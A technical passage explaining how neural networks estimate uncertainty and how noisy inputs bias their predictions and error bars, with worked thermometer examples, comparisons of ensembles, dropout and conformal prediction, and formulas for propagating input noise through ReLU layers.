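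The table makes the ensemble look better than it should in one respect. Straight-line fitting has a single best solution, so copies trained on the same data would agree and show no epistemic variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for such models. In real networks, disagreement among the copies depends on how many different solutions training can reach, which is related to the amount of data but does not directly measure it.

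Many people train several networks on squared error and treat the disagreement between their predictions as the total uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared this approach with their own method on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise. Learning the variance gave clearly better error bars, and combining several networks improved them further, especially away from the data.

### Confidence in classification

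A classifier's last layer produces one score zₖ for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

A network's confidence is usually measured by its largest predicted probability. Large networks are often overconfident, and a common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. T is normally 1, but temperature scaling chooses the value that gives the best negative log-likelihood on held-out examples. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 87% when T is 1 and 67% when T is 2. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

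Softmax probabilities serve the same purpose as the variance output in regression. They reflect how mixed the labels were among similar training inputs, but leave out uncertainty about the weights. Gal and Ghahramani show that a single network can give a category a probability close to 1 for an input far from any training data, because its scores keep growing in that direction. *Uncertainty Quality* describes a network trained on handwritten digits that began to classify a picture of a 1 as a 5 as the picture was rotated. For the pictures it called a 5, repeated passes with dropout gave widely varying probabilities. Averaging the probabilities from several networks or several dropout passes captures some of the uncertainty about the weights.

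Temperature scaling corrects for input noise only on average. If the held-out inputs come from a good and a poor instrument, the best temperature T is a compromise between the two. T is then fixed, so if an instrument gets worse, confidence can fall only if the network's scores change.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from the errors that a model makes on data it has not seen. The split version dates from the early 2000s and works with any model:

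1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. For each calibration example, record the size of the miss, |y − μ(x)|, and sort the misses from smallest to largest.
4. For 90% intervals, take the miss whose rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. The interval for a new input is μ(x) ± q.

With 199 calibration examples, q is the 180th smallest miss. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling all 200 would not change their joint distribution, the new miss is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks. It is therefore no larger than q with a probability of at least 180/200. In general the guarantee is

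P(y is in the interval) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the permitted miss rate. It needs no bell curves and no assumption that the network is any good, although a bad network gets wide intervals. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) analyses the trade-off in the first step: more training data improve the network, and more calibration data bring the coverage closer to its target.

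The miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set may give a higher one. If the examples are independent, a bound in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) implies that with 200 calibration examples, there is at most a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds the target by more than 8.7 percentage points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this kind of guarantee can fail for examples that are exchangeable but not independent, even with unlimited data.

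The guarantee still holds with noisy inputs because it applies to pairs of readings and labels. These pairs are exchangeable if the calibration readings and the new ones contain the same kind of noise. The misses already include errors from the thermometer, the meter and the network, so nobody has to estimate these separately. In the thermometer example, q for a 95% interval is about 4, as for the well-trained ensemble. For predicting the next label when the instruments are expected to stay the same, this is the strongest guarantee that any of these methods provides.

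The guarantee is an average over readings, though, and input noise makes this matter more. *Split Localized Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the basic method also has the right coverage at each input if the network has learned the true average and the scatter around it does not depend on the input. Input noise breaks the second condition wherever the relationship is curved. In the earlier example, where the output was the square of the room's distance from 20 degrees, labels scattered much more at a reading of 25 than at 20. A constant interval must extend about 5.5 units to each side to cover 90% of labels overall, and it then covers about 99% of them at a reading of 20 and about 55% at 25. Dividing each miss by a learned spread before sorting widens the interval where labels scatter more, which reduces the problem but does not always remove it.

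The value at the true input, f(ζ), has no such guarantee. In the thermometer example, the interval contains the true output more often than it contains the label because the meter's error is independent of everything else. If a shared power supply instead disturbed both instruments so that the meter's error was always twice the thermometer's, the recorded output would always be exactly twice the reading. A network could then predict it perfectly, and q would shrink to zero. The zero-width interval would contain every label but almost never the true output. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) studies errors in the labels alone. It finds that calibrating on noisy labels still covers the correct ones in many realistic cases, but proves that for any nontrivial noise, some way of scoring misses makes it cover the correct labels less often.

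The guarantee also fails when the noise changes. If the standard deviation of the thermometer's error grows from 1 degree to 2, while the rooms and the network remain the same, the variance of the recorded output around the prediction rises from 4.2 to about 11.9, and the 95% interval of ±4 contains only about 76% of labels. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) considers calibration data in which some cases have larger or smaller errors than the data in use. Larger errors make the intervals too wide but preserve their coverage, whereas smaller errors can leave too few labels inside them.

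*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes two extensions for changing conditions. The first reweights the calibration cases when the mix of inputs changes, which requires estimating how much more or less common each input has become. This is the wrong correction for a new thermometer, which also changes how labels scatter at a given reading. The second keeps adjusting the intervals according to whether recent ones contained their labels. It can follow a change in the noise, but only while someone keeps recording labels.

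### Cost and calibration in recent comparisons

The methods put their costs in different places. The figures below are typical ones for regression, except for temperature scaling.

| Method | What the stated uncertainty counts | Training | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance outputs | Label scatter | One run | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | Last-layer weights and label scatter | One run, then one small matrix | 1 |
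| Variational inference | Weights and label scatter | One longer run, twice the parameters | About 50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights and a label-noise term | One run | 10 to 50 |
| Deep ensemble | Weights and label scatter | Five runs | 5 |
| Temperature scaling | Mixed labels, corrected on average | One run and a held-out set | 1 |
| Split conformal | All misses on held-out labels | One run and a held-out set | 1 |

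A small number of runs gives only an imprecise estimate of the spread in a network's predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison for engineering simulations, estimates the sampling error of the standard deviation at about 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for an ensemble of five. Extra dropout passes take little compute after training, but each extra ensemble member needs a full training run.

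Reviewers tend to rank ensembles first for calibration. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists strong calibration among the advantages of ensembles and says that dropout explores only one solution and underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports a general view that ensembles and Laplace methods have overtaken dropout. Lafage and colleagues' regression benchmark fits this ranking, since ensembles of five small networks had the best negative log-likelihood on both datasets and dropout did worse than a single network with a variance output. For image classification, their ensemble of three large networks was more accurate than one network but less well calibrated before temperature scaling.

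Some results from 2026 contradict the ranking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a ten-member ensemble gave better predictions of how a car's bumper beam deforms, but its intervals covered less than half as many cases as they should have. Dropout with learned rates reached full coverage with a tenth as much training. But in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), which tested physics simulations, dropout intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered about 77%, while conformal prediction covered 89%.

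Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) help explain the disagreement in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They trained small fully connected networks on one artificial and four real datasets, drawing 50 random training sets of each size. The table shows the average coverage of intervals meant to contain 90% of labels, at the largest training size for each dataset.

| Method | Artificial (500) | Building energy (200) | Concrete strength (500) | Robot arm (500) | Yacht resistance (100) |
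|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with variance output | 4% | 2% | 11% | 20% | 0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84% | 92% | 59% | 85% | 76% |
| Deep ensemble | 56% | 81% | 39% | 69% | 89% |
| Variational inference | 77% | 86% | 55% | 72% | 80% |
| Split conformal | 87% | 92% | 59% | 90% | 71% |

No method is always best, and on some datasets the ranking changes with the amount of training data. On the building data, dropout's forecasts scored reliably better than the ensemble's with 50 training examples but reliably worse with 200.

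In the first row, the networks fitted their training labels so closely that the learned variance collapsed towards zero. Zhan and colleagues had trained each network for a fixed 500 passes through the data and, unlike Nix and Weigend, had not set aside a separate half of the data to fit the variance. The uncertainty of an ensemble of such networks then comes only from disagreement among them, which explains much of the ensemble's poor coverage here. Input noise enters these methods only through the learned label variance, so the collapse also removes input noise from the stated uncertainty. Conformal prediction is less vulnerable because it measures errors on examples that the network did not train on.

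Conformal prediction's 59% coverage on the concrete data is therefore surprising, and with 50 training sets it is too far below 90% to be chance. The most likely explanation is that the calibration and test cases were not exchangeable. Zhan and colleagues tested on one fixed 30% of each dataset, and a fixed block of rows can easily contain different concrete mixtures from the rest of the file. The drop in coverage from 93% with 50 training examples to 59% with 500 is consistent with this explanation. One would expect such a drop if the networks kept improving on the kinds of concrete they were trained and calibrated on, but improved much less on the kinds in the test set.

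## What input noise does to predictions and error bars, in theory

In the methods described so far, input noise affects the stated uncertainty only by adding scatter to the labels. A few steps of algebra give the exact effect of input noise on predictions and error bars when the relationship is a straight line, and similar algebra gives a good approximation when the relationship is curved and the noise is small.

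### Why noisy inputs flatten a line

Suppose the label is y = βζ + e and the reading is x = ζ + u, with everything centred on zero so that no constant is needed. The true inputs have standard deviation σrange and the input noise has standard deviation σx. With plenty of data, the least-squares line through the pairs (x, y) has slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x), where the covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, the first of his two papers on the subject, works out both parts. The input noise is unrelated to the true input and to the label noise, so it adds nothing to the covariance:

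Cov(x, y) = Cov(ζ + u, βζ + e) = βσrange².

It does widen the spread of the readings:

Var(x) = σrange² + σx².

Dividing one by the other gives

fitted slope = β × 1/(1 + (σx/σrange)²).

This fraction is called the attenuation factor. In the thermometer example, σx is 1 degree and σrange is 2 degrees, so the factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The fitted slope is therefore 1.6 instead of the true 2. Ting's example is the brightness of a star's spectrum at one wavelength, which varies between stars by about 10% of its normal level. A measurement error of 1% gives a factor of 0.99, and an error of 10%, typical of faint stars in large surveys, gives 0.5.

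The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so more data only fix the flattened slope more precisely. With 1,000 rooms, the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.029 around 1.6, and with 100,000 rooms 0.003. Spicker and colleagues make the same point about prediction error. In a favourable case, they write the expected squared error of a network as

σy² + C₁/k + C₂/n^(1−δ),

where σy² is the variance of the label noise, k is the number of readings averaged for each person, n is the number of people, C₁ and C₂ are constants and δ is a small positive number. More people shrink only the last term. In the thermometer example, a line fitted to 1,000 rooms has an estimation error of about 0.008, while the thermometer contributes 3.2. Extra readings of each room, unlike extra rooms, would reduce the 3.2.

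More accurate labels do not correct the slope either, because the label noise e does not appear in the covariance. A perfect output meter would reduce the variance of the recorded output from 4.2 to 3.2 but leave the slope at 1.6.

A weight penalty, which discourages large weights during training, either worsens the attenuation or leaves it unchanged. For a line, it adds a positive number to the slope's denominator, Var(x). With a penalty of 1, the thermometer slope falls from 8/5 = 1.6 to 8/6 = 1.33. In Ting's formula for several inputs, the noise variance appears where a penalty would, so input noise acts like an unintended weight penalty. In his second paper, Ting tried a range of penalty strengths on a small network, and the attenuation stayed the same.

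Ting calls attenuation a bias, although the flattened slope is the right one for forecasting from noisy readings. Both descriptions are correct because they average over different cases. In rooms that are truly at 25 degrees, the readings average 25 and the predictions average 48 units, but the machines produce 50. In rooms whose reading is 25, the machines produce 48 on average, as predicted. An astronomer who selects the stars with the highest true metal content will therefore find their predictions too low, but predictions for the stars with the highest predicted content will be right on average.

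Ting also argues that a common remedy, collecting training examples more evenly across the range, does not prevent attenuation. A training set that spans a wider range has an attenuation factor closer to 1, because σrange is larger, but the steeper slope makes forecasts too extreme for a population with a narrower range.

Extra inputs reduce the shrinkage only if they carry overlapping information. Ting shows that when the true inputs are independent of one another, each coefficient shrinks by its own factor, however many inputs there are. If ten equally sensitive sensors respond to the same quantity with independent errors, the errors partly cancel. When each sensor's noise is as large as its signal, the factor rises from 0.5 for one sensor to 10/11 ≈ 0.91 for ten. In Ting's linear fits to simulated spectra with 1% noise, 100 wavelengths that all responded to metal content gave a factor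 of 0.998. When the stars' temperatures also varied by up to ±2,000 degrees, the signals at those wavelengths no longer varied together and the factor fell to 0.81.

If the labels are more precise than the inputs, it can help to predict the reading from the label and then invert the model, as Ting recommends, because noise in a predicted quantity does not flatten the line. In the thermometer example, regressing the reading on the recorded output gives a slope of 8/17, which inverts to 2.125 units per degree. This is much closer to the true 2 than 1.6 is, and the remaining error comes from the meter.

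Attenuation is stronger for curved terms. Ting estimates that when the true inputs vary ten times as much as the noise, a linear term loses about 1% of its size, a squared term 4% and a cubic term 8%. His simulations spread the true inputs evenly over a range. If the inputs follow a bell curve instead, the squared and cubic terms are multiplied by exactly the square and cube of the linear term's factor, so they lose only about 2% and 3%. The loss therefore depends on the shape of the input distribution as well as its spread, and no single correction factor suits every network.

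### Small errors in a curved relationship

For a general function f, one can start from what a reading reveals about the true input. Write ζ = m + Δ, where m is the average true input behind the reading and Δ is the remaining error, which averages zero and has covariance matrix S. If Δ is small, f is close to

f(m) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient g lists the slope of f with respect to each input. The Hessian H here holds the second derivatives of f with respect to the inputs, which describe how those slopes change. Averaging over Δ removes the middle term, because positive and negative errors cancel. The last term does not cancel, because it depends on squared errors. The result is

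average label ≈ f(m) + ½ tr(HS)  
variance of the label ≈ σy² + gᵀSg,

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one input, the mean shifts by half the second derivative times the variance of Δ, and the variance grows by the squared slope times the variance of Δ. *DnNP* (2026), a paper from Northeastern University, proves both formulas for bell-shaped Δ and bounds what they leave out.

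S is the uncertainty that remains after the reading. When the noise is classical, S is smaller than the instrument's error variance. For the thermometer, the error variance is 1 and S is 0.8.

The mean shifts because errors in either direction push the output the same way wherever f curves upward. The variance grows because a steep function turns a small input error into a large output error. The earlier machine whose output is the square of the room's distance from 20 degrees shows both effects:

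| Reading | Average true temperature | Slope of f there | Shift in mean | Added variance, by formula | Added variance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 22.5 | 22 | 4 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 14.08 |
| 25 | 24 | 8 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 52.48 |

The thermometer contributes about 40 times as much variance at 25 as at 20. In the formula, doubling the slope quadruples the added variance. The formula fails at the flat point, where the true added variance comes entirely from curvature. An error bar based only on the slope would include just the meter's error there, giving a standard deviation of 1 when the correct value is 1.5.

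The approximation also depends on where the slope is taken. Spicker and colleagues take it at the population's average input, which is enough for comparing study designs. For this machine, the slope is zero at the average input of 20 degrees, so their version would add no variance at any temperature.

With several inputs, the added variance also depends on the covariance between their errors. Suppose an output rises by 3 units per degree of one temperature and falls by 3 units per degree of another, and each temperature has a remaining variance of 0.5. If the errors are independent, they add 9 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 9 to the output variance. If they have a covariance of 0.4, they add only 9 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8) = 1.8, because errors shared by the two temperatures cancel. If the output instead rose by 3 units per degree of each temperature, the same covariance would raise the added variance to 16.2.

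Evdokimov and Zeleneev (2023), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables*, expand around the reading itself instead of the best guess behind it. For one input, their formula is

average label at reading x ≈ f(x) + v(x)f′(x)s(x) + ½v(x)f″(x) + f′(x)v′(x).

Here v(x) is the variance of the input noise when the true input is x, and s(x) is the slope of the logarithm of the true inputs' density. In a bell-shaped population, s(x) is negative above the average and positive below it, so the second term pulls predictions towards the middle. This extends attenuation to curves. At a thermometer reading of 25, the formula gives 50 − 2.5 = 47.5, while the exact value is 48, so the approximation is already slightly off when the noise is half as large as the spread of the inputs.

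The last term matters when the noise itself changes with the true input. For example, a lidar's error might have a standard deviation of 10% of the distance, with all distances equally common. Readings scatter more widely for objects beyond 10 metres than for nearer ones, so more of the farther objects produce a reading of 10 metres. The variance is 0.01 × distance², which increases by 0.2 per metre at 10 metres, so the average true distance behind that reading is about 10.2 metres. The lidar's readings are unbiased for any given object, but a reading of 10 metres is about 0.2 metres too low on average.

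Evdokimov and Zeleneev use their formula to estimate v(x) without knowing it in advance. They need a second variable that is related to the true input but gives no further information about the label once the true input is known, such as the group to which each case belongs. In the earlier example, the average output at a reading of 25 was 48 in a building whose rooms averaged 20 degrees, and 50.4 in one whose rooms averaged 26. The machines are the same, so these two outputs would be equal if the thermometers were exact. With equal numbers of rooms from each building, their method estimates the thermometer's error variance as 1.10 (the true value is 1) and the output at a true temperature of 25 degrees as 50.1 (the true value is 50). The method needs more data than ordinary regression because it must estimate slopes as well as averages, and it would fail if the machines differed between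 the buildings.

### Matched and mismatched noise

A new example shows how these effects combine in error bars. The true input ζ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is y = 2ζ plus label noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the readings have input noise of standard deviation 0.5. Training data is unlimited, so the only errors come from noise.

Input noise attenuates the slope by a factor of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the best slope for a network trained on these noisy readings is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The variance of the true input given the reading is 1 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.2. Multiplying this by the square of the true slope and adding the label noise gives a predictive variance of 4 × 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81, or a standard deviation of 0.9. A network that learns its variance will learn 0.81, and its 95% intervals of ±1.76 will contain 95% of new labels if the noise stays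 the same. Almost all of that width comes from the input noise, since removing the label noise would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.894.

A network trained on exact inputs learns a slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If it then receives noisy inputs, its error is e − 2u, where e is the label noise and u is the input noise. The variance of this error is 0.01 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.01, so its standard deviation is about 1.005. The network still predicts 0.1, so its nominal 95% interval of ±0.196 covers about 15% of labels.

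The opposite mismatch, training on noisy readings and predicting from exact ones, makes the intervals too wide and the predictions too flat. At an input of 2, the network predicts 3.2, which is 0.8 below the average label of 4. The interval of 3.2 ± 1.76 still contains 4, so a coverage check would not reveal this bias. The table compares all four combinations, with the negative log-likelihood averaged over new cases.

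| Trained on | Used on | Prediction at a reading of 2 | Average label there | Stated standard deviation | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | Exact inputs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 95% | −0.88 |
| Noisy inputs | Noisy inputs | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 95% | 1.31 |
| Exact inputs | Noisy inputs | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 15% | 49.1 |
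| Noisy inputs | Exact inputs | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.41 | Over 99.9% | 0.92 |

Smaller mismatches do less harm if the network was trained on noisy inputs. When the network trained at a noise of 0.5 is tested on readings with a noise of 0.6, its coverage falls to 91%, and at a noise of 1 it falls to 71%.

A network trained on exact inputs tolerates much less input noise. Noise of only 0.05, a twentieth of the spread of the true inputs, cuts its coverage to 83%, even though attenuation at that level is a negligible 0.25%. Attenuation depends on the input noise relative to the spread of the inputs, while overconfidence depends on the input noise times the slope, relative to the label noise. The slope turns an input error of 0.05 into an output error of 0.1, as large as the label noise. Ting's rule of thumb, which is based on attenuation, is that the bias becomes important when the inputs vary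 ten times as much as the noise or less. Such a rule can miss serious overconfidence when the labels are precise.

Luijken and colleagues simulated three of these four combinations, with a million cases in each comparison, and give a formula for how much matched noise reduces a model's ability to tell two groups apart. Suppose a blood test averages one unit higher in patients with a disease than in those without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A randomly chosen patient with the disease then has a higher reading than a randomly chosen patient without it 76% of the time. Adding measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces this to 74%, even if a model trained on the noisier readings is perfectly calibrated. A constant error that affects both groups equally does not change this percentage.

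### A theorem about models that ignore input noise

*DnNP* proves that a certain kind of plug-in model can never match the correct forecast. The paper is about neural processes, which are networks that learn from many related tasks and can adapt to a new one from a few examples. The proof holds the task description fixed, so it also applies to an ordinary regression network.

The theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a forecast Q is from the true distribution P. The divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over outcomes y drawn from P, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. This equals the average negative log-likelihood of Q minus that of P, so it is the extra loss from forecasting Q instead of P. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

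In the theorem, the plug-in model may predict any centre c it likes at each reading, but its variance is fixed at σy², the variance of the label noise alone. If the true distribution of the label at that reading has mean μ and variance v, then

divergence ≥ (μ − c)²/(2σy²) + ½(r − 1 − ln r), with r = v/σy².

The proof uses two facts. The average score of a given bell-curve forecast depends only on the mean and variance of the outcomes. Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve is the most unpredictable, which limits how badly the true distribution can score. The difference between the forecast's average score and this limit gives the bound.

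The best choice of centre, c = μ, removes the first term. The second term is positive when r exceeds 1, which happens whenever uncertainty about the true input affects the output. The paper calls this term irreducible.

For small noise, r is 1 + gᵀSg/σy², and ½(r − 1 − ln r) is about (r − 1)²/4. If every input has the same remaining variance τ² and the errors are independent, the gap is about

τ⁴‖g‖⁴/(4σy⁴),

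where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Doubling the steepness of the function multiplies the gap by 16, and so does doubling τ or halving the label noise.

This approximation works only while the input noise adds much less variance than the label noise. In the worked example, the bound is exact because the true distribution is a bell curve, so one can compare it with the fourth-power formula:

| Input noise | Added variance ÷ label variance | Exact gap | Fourth-power formula |
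|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0058 | 0.0064 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 37.8 | 1,600 |

When the added variance is large, the gap grows roughly with the square of the gradient. At an input noise of 0.5, the gap is still 37.8, which means that the correct forecast assigns a typical outcome e^37.8 times the probability density that the plug-in model does.

### How much the theorem depends on the fixed variance

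The result depends almost entirely on a condition stated in the paper's abstract, that the model's observation variance is fixed. Ordinary training does not meet this condition. In the worked example, training a network on squared error and then setting s² to the average squared error on new cases gives 0.81. A network with Nix and Weigend's variance output will learn the same value. The true distribution of the label at a reading x is normal with mean 1.6x and variance 0.81. Either network can match this distribution exactly, so the divergence is zero even though neither network represents input noise.

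The paper's other theorem, that a model with a denoising step can close the gap, assumes that the model has learned both the true function and the exact distribution of the true input behind each reading. The paper is therefore comparing an idealized noise-aware model with a plug-in model whose variance is not allowed to adjust. This comparison shows that the stated variance has to include the effect of input noise, but not that a network has to model the true input to include it. The theorem may not even cover the paper's own baselines, because the paper's formula for scoring forecasts allows a separate standard deviation for each prediction.

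Some real situations resemble the theorem's premise. A researcher might take the label variance from the output meter's specification instead of estimating it from errors. Or a network might be trained on clean data and used on noisy data, so that the variance it learned is the label noise alone. In the worked example, that network's average divergence from the correct forecast is 47.8. Of this, 10 comes from its slope being wrong for noisy readings and 37.8 from its variance being too small.

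### What remains when the function is curved

A single learned variance is enough for a straight line with bell-shaped noise because the noise adds the same variance at every reading. For the machine with the squared output, the best single standard deviation is about 3.5, but the correct value is 1.5 at a reading of 20 and 7.3 at a reading of 25. By the formula in the theorem, the divergence is at least 0.44 at 20 and 0.91 at 25, even if the network predicts the right centre at both. A network that outputs a variance for each reading can remove this part of the divergence, given enough data.

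The forecast can still have the wrong shape. When the reading is 20, the room may be a little warmer or colder than that, and either difference raises the output, so the labels have a long upper tail. A bell curve with the correct mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 1.5 gives a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.8. The interval contains about 95% of labels, but about 4% lie above it and less than 1% below it, instead of 2.5% on each side. Someone relying on this forecast would therefore underestimate the frequency of outputs above 3.8 by more than a third.

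A jump in the function has a stronger effect. Suppose the earlier machine that switches off at 30 degrees produces 100 units when it is on. At a thermometer reading of 30, the output is equally likely to be 100 or 0. The best bell curve is centred at 50 units, a value the output never takes. The small-noise expansion does not apply, because the function has no slope at the jump. Bishop's mixture density network could describe this case with one narrow curve near 0 and another near 100, without being given the thermometer's error. A flexible enough plug-in network therefore has no irreducible gap in predicting labels, even when the function is curved, as long as the noise stays the same. But it has to learn the width and shape of the scatter from examples at each kind of reading, whereas a model given the input noise and the function could calculate them. This makes flexible plug-in models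 most vulnerable in steep regions with few training examples.

### What remains when the noise varies

In the earlier thermometer example, a network predicts the same spread for good and poor thermometers if its inputs don't identify which one a reading comes from. Its intervals can then be too narrow for the poor thermometer and too wide for the good one. Suppose half the readings in the worked example are exact and half have a noise of 0.5. At a reading of 0, a network with a variance output learns a standard deviation of 0.62 for both kinds, and its 95% interval covers only about 82% of labels for the noisy ones. A more flexible forecast does not help, because even a mixture density network that learned the shape of the pooled scatter perfectly would give the same forecast for both kinds. If the network also receives the noise level of each reading, the relationship within each group is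 again a straight line with constant scatter, and a learned variance gives the correct spread for each group.

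## Calculating how input noise passes through a trained network

A network that receives each reading's noise level as an extra input has to learn the effect of that noise from training examples. Often the network is already trained and there are no plans to retrain it. The user can then calculate the effect from the instrument's specification instead. The user treats the trained network as a fixed function g, whose input X follows a known distribution, usually a bell curve centred on the reading, and finds the mean and standard deviation of g(X). The four main methods are Monte Carlo sampling, linearization, the unscented transform and moment propagation.

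### Four ways to treat one unit

Monte Carlo sampling draws many inputs from the noise distribution, runs the network on each and summarizes the outputs. It works for any network and any noise, and it recovers the shape of the output distribution. For the earlier machine that switches off at 30 degrees, it would show outputs near 100 and outputs near 0, with nothing in between. It converges slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

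Linearization replaces the network g with its tangent at the mean input m. If S is the covariance of the input and ∇g is the gradient at m, the linearized output has mean g(m) and variance ∇gᵀS∇g. This is the small-noise formula from the previous section without its curvature terms. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Engineers developed the unscented transform in the 1990s for tracking moving objects. For a network with n inputs, it picks 2n + 1 points, weighted so that their mean and covariance match those of the input. It runs the network on each point and takes the weighted mean and variance of the outputs.

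Moment propagation carries a mean and a covariance through the network one layer at a time, using a formula for how each step changes them.

A single ReLU unit can show how much these differ. Suppose its input has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1.

| Method | Mean output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (noise ignored) | 0 | none given |
| Linearization | 0 | 0 |
| Unscented, outer points 1.73 standard deviations away | 0.21 | 0.46 |
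| Unscented, outer points very close to the mean | 0 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs | 0.20, give or take 0.004 | about 0.41 |
| Exact formula | 0.198 | 0.413 |

If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, linearization gives an output standard deviation of zero because the ReLU is flat at −0.5, although the input is positive 31% of the time. If the mean is +0.5 instead, linearization gives an output mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the true values are 0.70 and 0.74. Linearization therefore understates the output spread of units whose mean input is just below the threshold and overstates it for units whose mean input is just above.

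The accuracy of the unscented transform depends on where its points fall. It does quite well here when the three points are well spread out, but when they are close together, they all land on the flat part and the transform is no better than linearization. Well-spread points can also fail. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a sine wave that crosses zero at exactly the three chosen points, so the transform computes an output of zero with no spread.

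### The exact answer for one hidden layer

For a network with a single hidden ReLU layer and bell-shaped input noise, moment propagation involves no approximation. Thompson and McCrory (2026), of the UK's National Physical Laboratory, give the formulas in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* ("multi-layer perceptron" is another name for a fully connected feedforward network). The number going into each hidden unit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped inputs, so it is bell-shaped as well, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. After the ReLU,

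mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)  
mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. For μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, Φ is 0.309 and φ is 0.352, which gives the exact values in the table.

The output adds up many units, so its variance also depends on how the units vary together. Write a and b for the values of μ/σ in two units and ρ for the correlation between their inputs. Then the average product of their outputs is σ₁σ₂ times

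(ab + ρ)Φ₂(a, b) + bφ(a)Φ((b − ρa)/r) + aφ(b)Φ((a − ρb)/r) + r²φ₂(a, b),

where r² = 1 − ρ², and φ₂ and Φ₂ are the two-dimensional versions of φ and Φ with correlation ρ. Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. If both units have μ = −0.5 and σ = 1 and their inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance of their outputs is 0.064. The last layer is another weighted sum, so the output's mean and variance follow directly from these quantities.

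Thompson and McCrory checked the formulas on a model that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells, meaning how much of their capacity remains. Its two inputs come from electrical impedance spectroscopy, which measures how a cell responds to alternating current, and they are uncertain because the temperature fluctuates during the measurement. The network had 12 hidden units and was trained on 124 samples. Thompson and McCrory compared the formulas' results with Monte Carlo estimates for each of 40 test samples.

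| Monte Carlo runs | Typical difference in mean | Typical difference in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00031 |
| 10,000 | 0.00065 | 0.00011 |
| 100,000 | 0.00020 | 0.000033 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000068 | 0.000010 |

The differences shrink almost exactly as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, as expected if the formulas are right and the only error comes from sampling. (The paper's text gives both differences as below 0.00001 at a million runs, but its table gives 0.000068 for the mean.) This is strong evidence that the algebra is correct, but the check doesn't test whether the resulting intervals contain the cells' actual health, because it compares two calculations on the same fixed network and never uses the test cells' measured health.

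Thompson and McCrory analyse a fixed network partly because a tester may have only black-box access to it. But their formulas require the weights, so such a tester would have to use sampling or the unscented transform.

### Why deeper networks need an approximation

The formulas require a normally distributed input, and a ReLU's output isn't normally distributed. In the example, the unit outputs exactly zero 69% of the time and a positive number otherwise. A second hidden layer receives sums of such outputs, and the means and covariances of those sums no longer determine the distribution of its ReLUs' outputs. Kuang and Lin note that calculating a deep network's exact output distribution is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network.

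The usual solution is to pretend. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, set out the procedure:

1. Start with the mean m and covariance S of the input.
2. Apply the layer's weights. The mean becomes Wm + b and the covariance WSWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat the results as bell-shaped and calculate their mean and covariance after the ReLU.
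4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer.

The central limit theorem justifies step 3 because a sum of many weakly dependent quantities has a nearly bell-shaped distribution, whatever the distribution of each one. The approximation works best in wide layers where no small group of units dominates the sum. With very few units, the error can be large. Suppose the example unit feeds a second unit that subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. The second unit is active in 6.7% of cases, and its average output is 0.029. Replacing the first unit's output distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and standard deviation gives 2.6% and 0.004, so the average is too small by a factor of seven.

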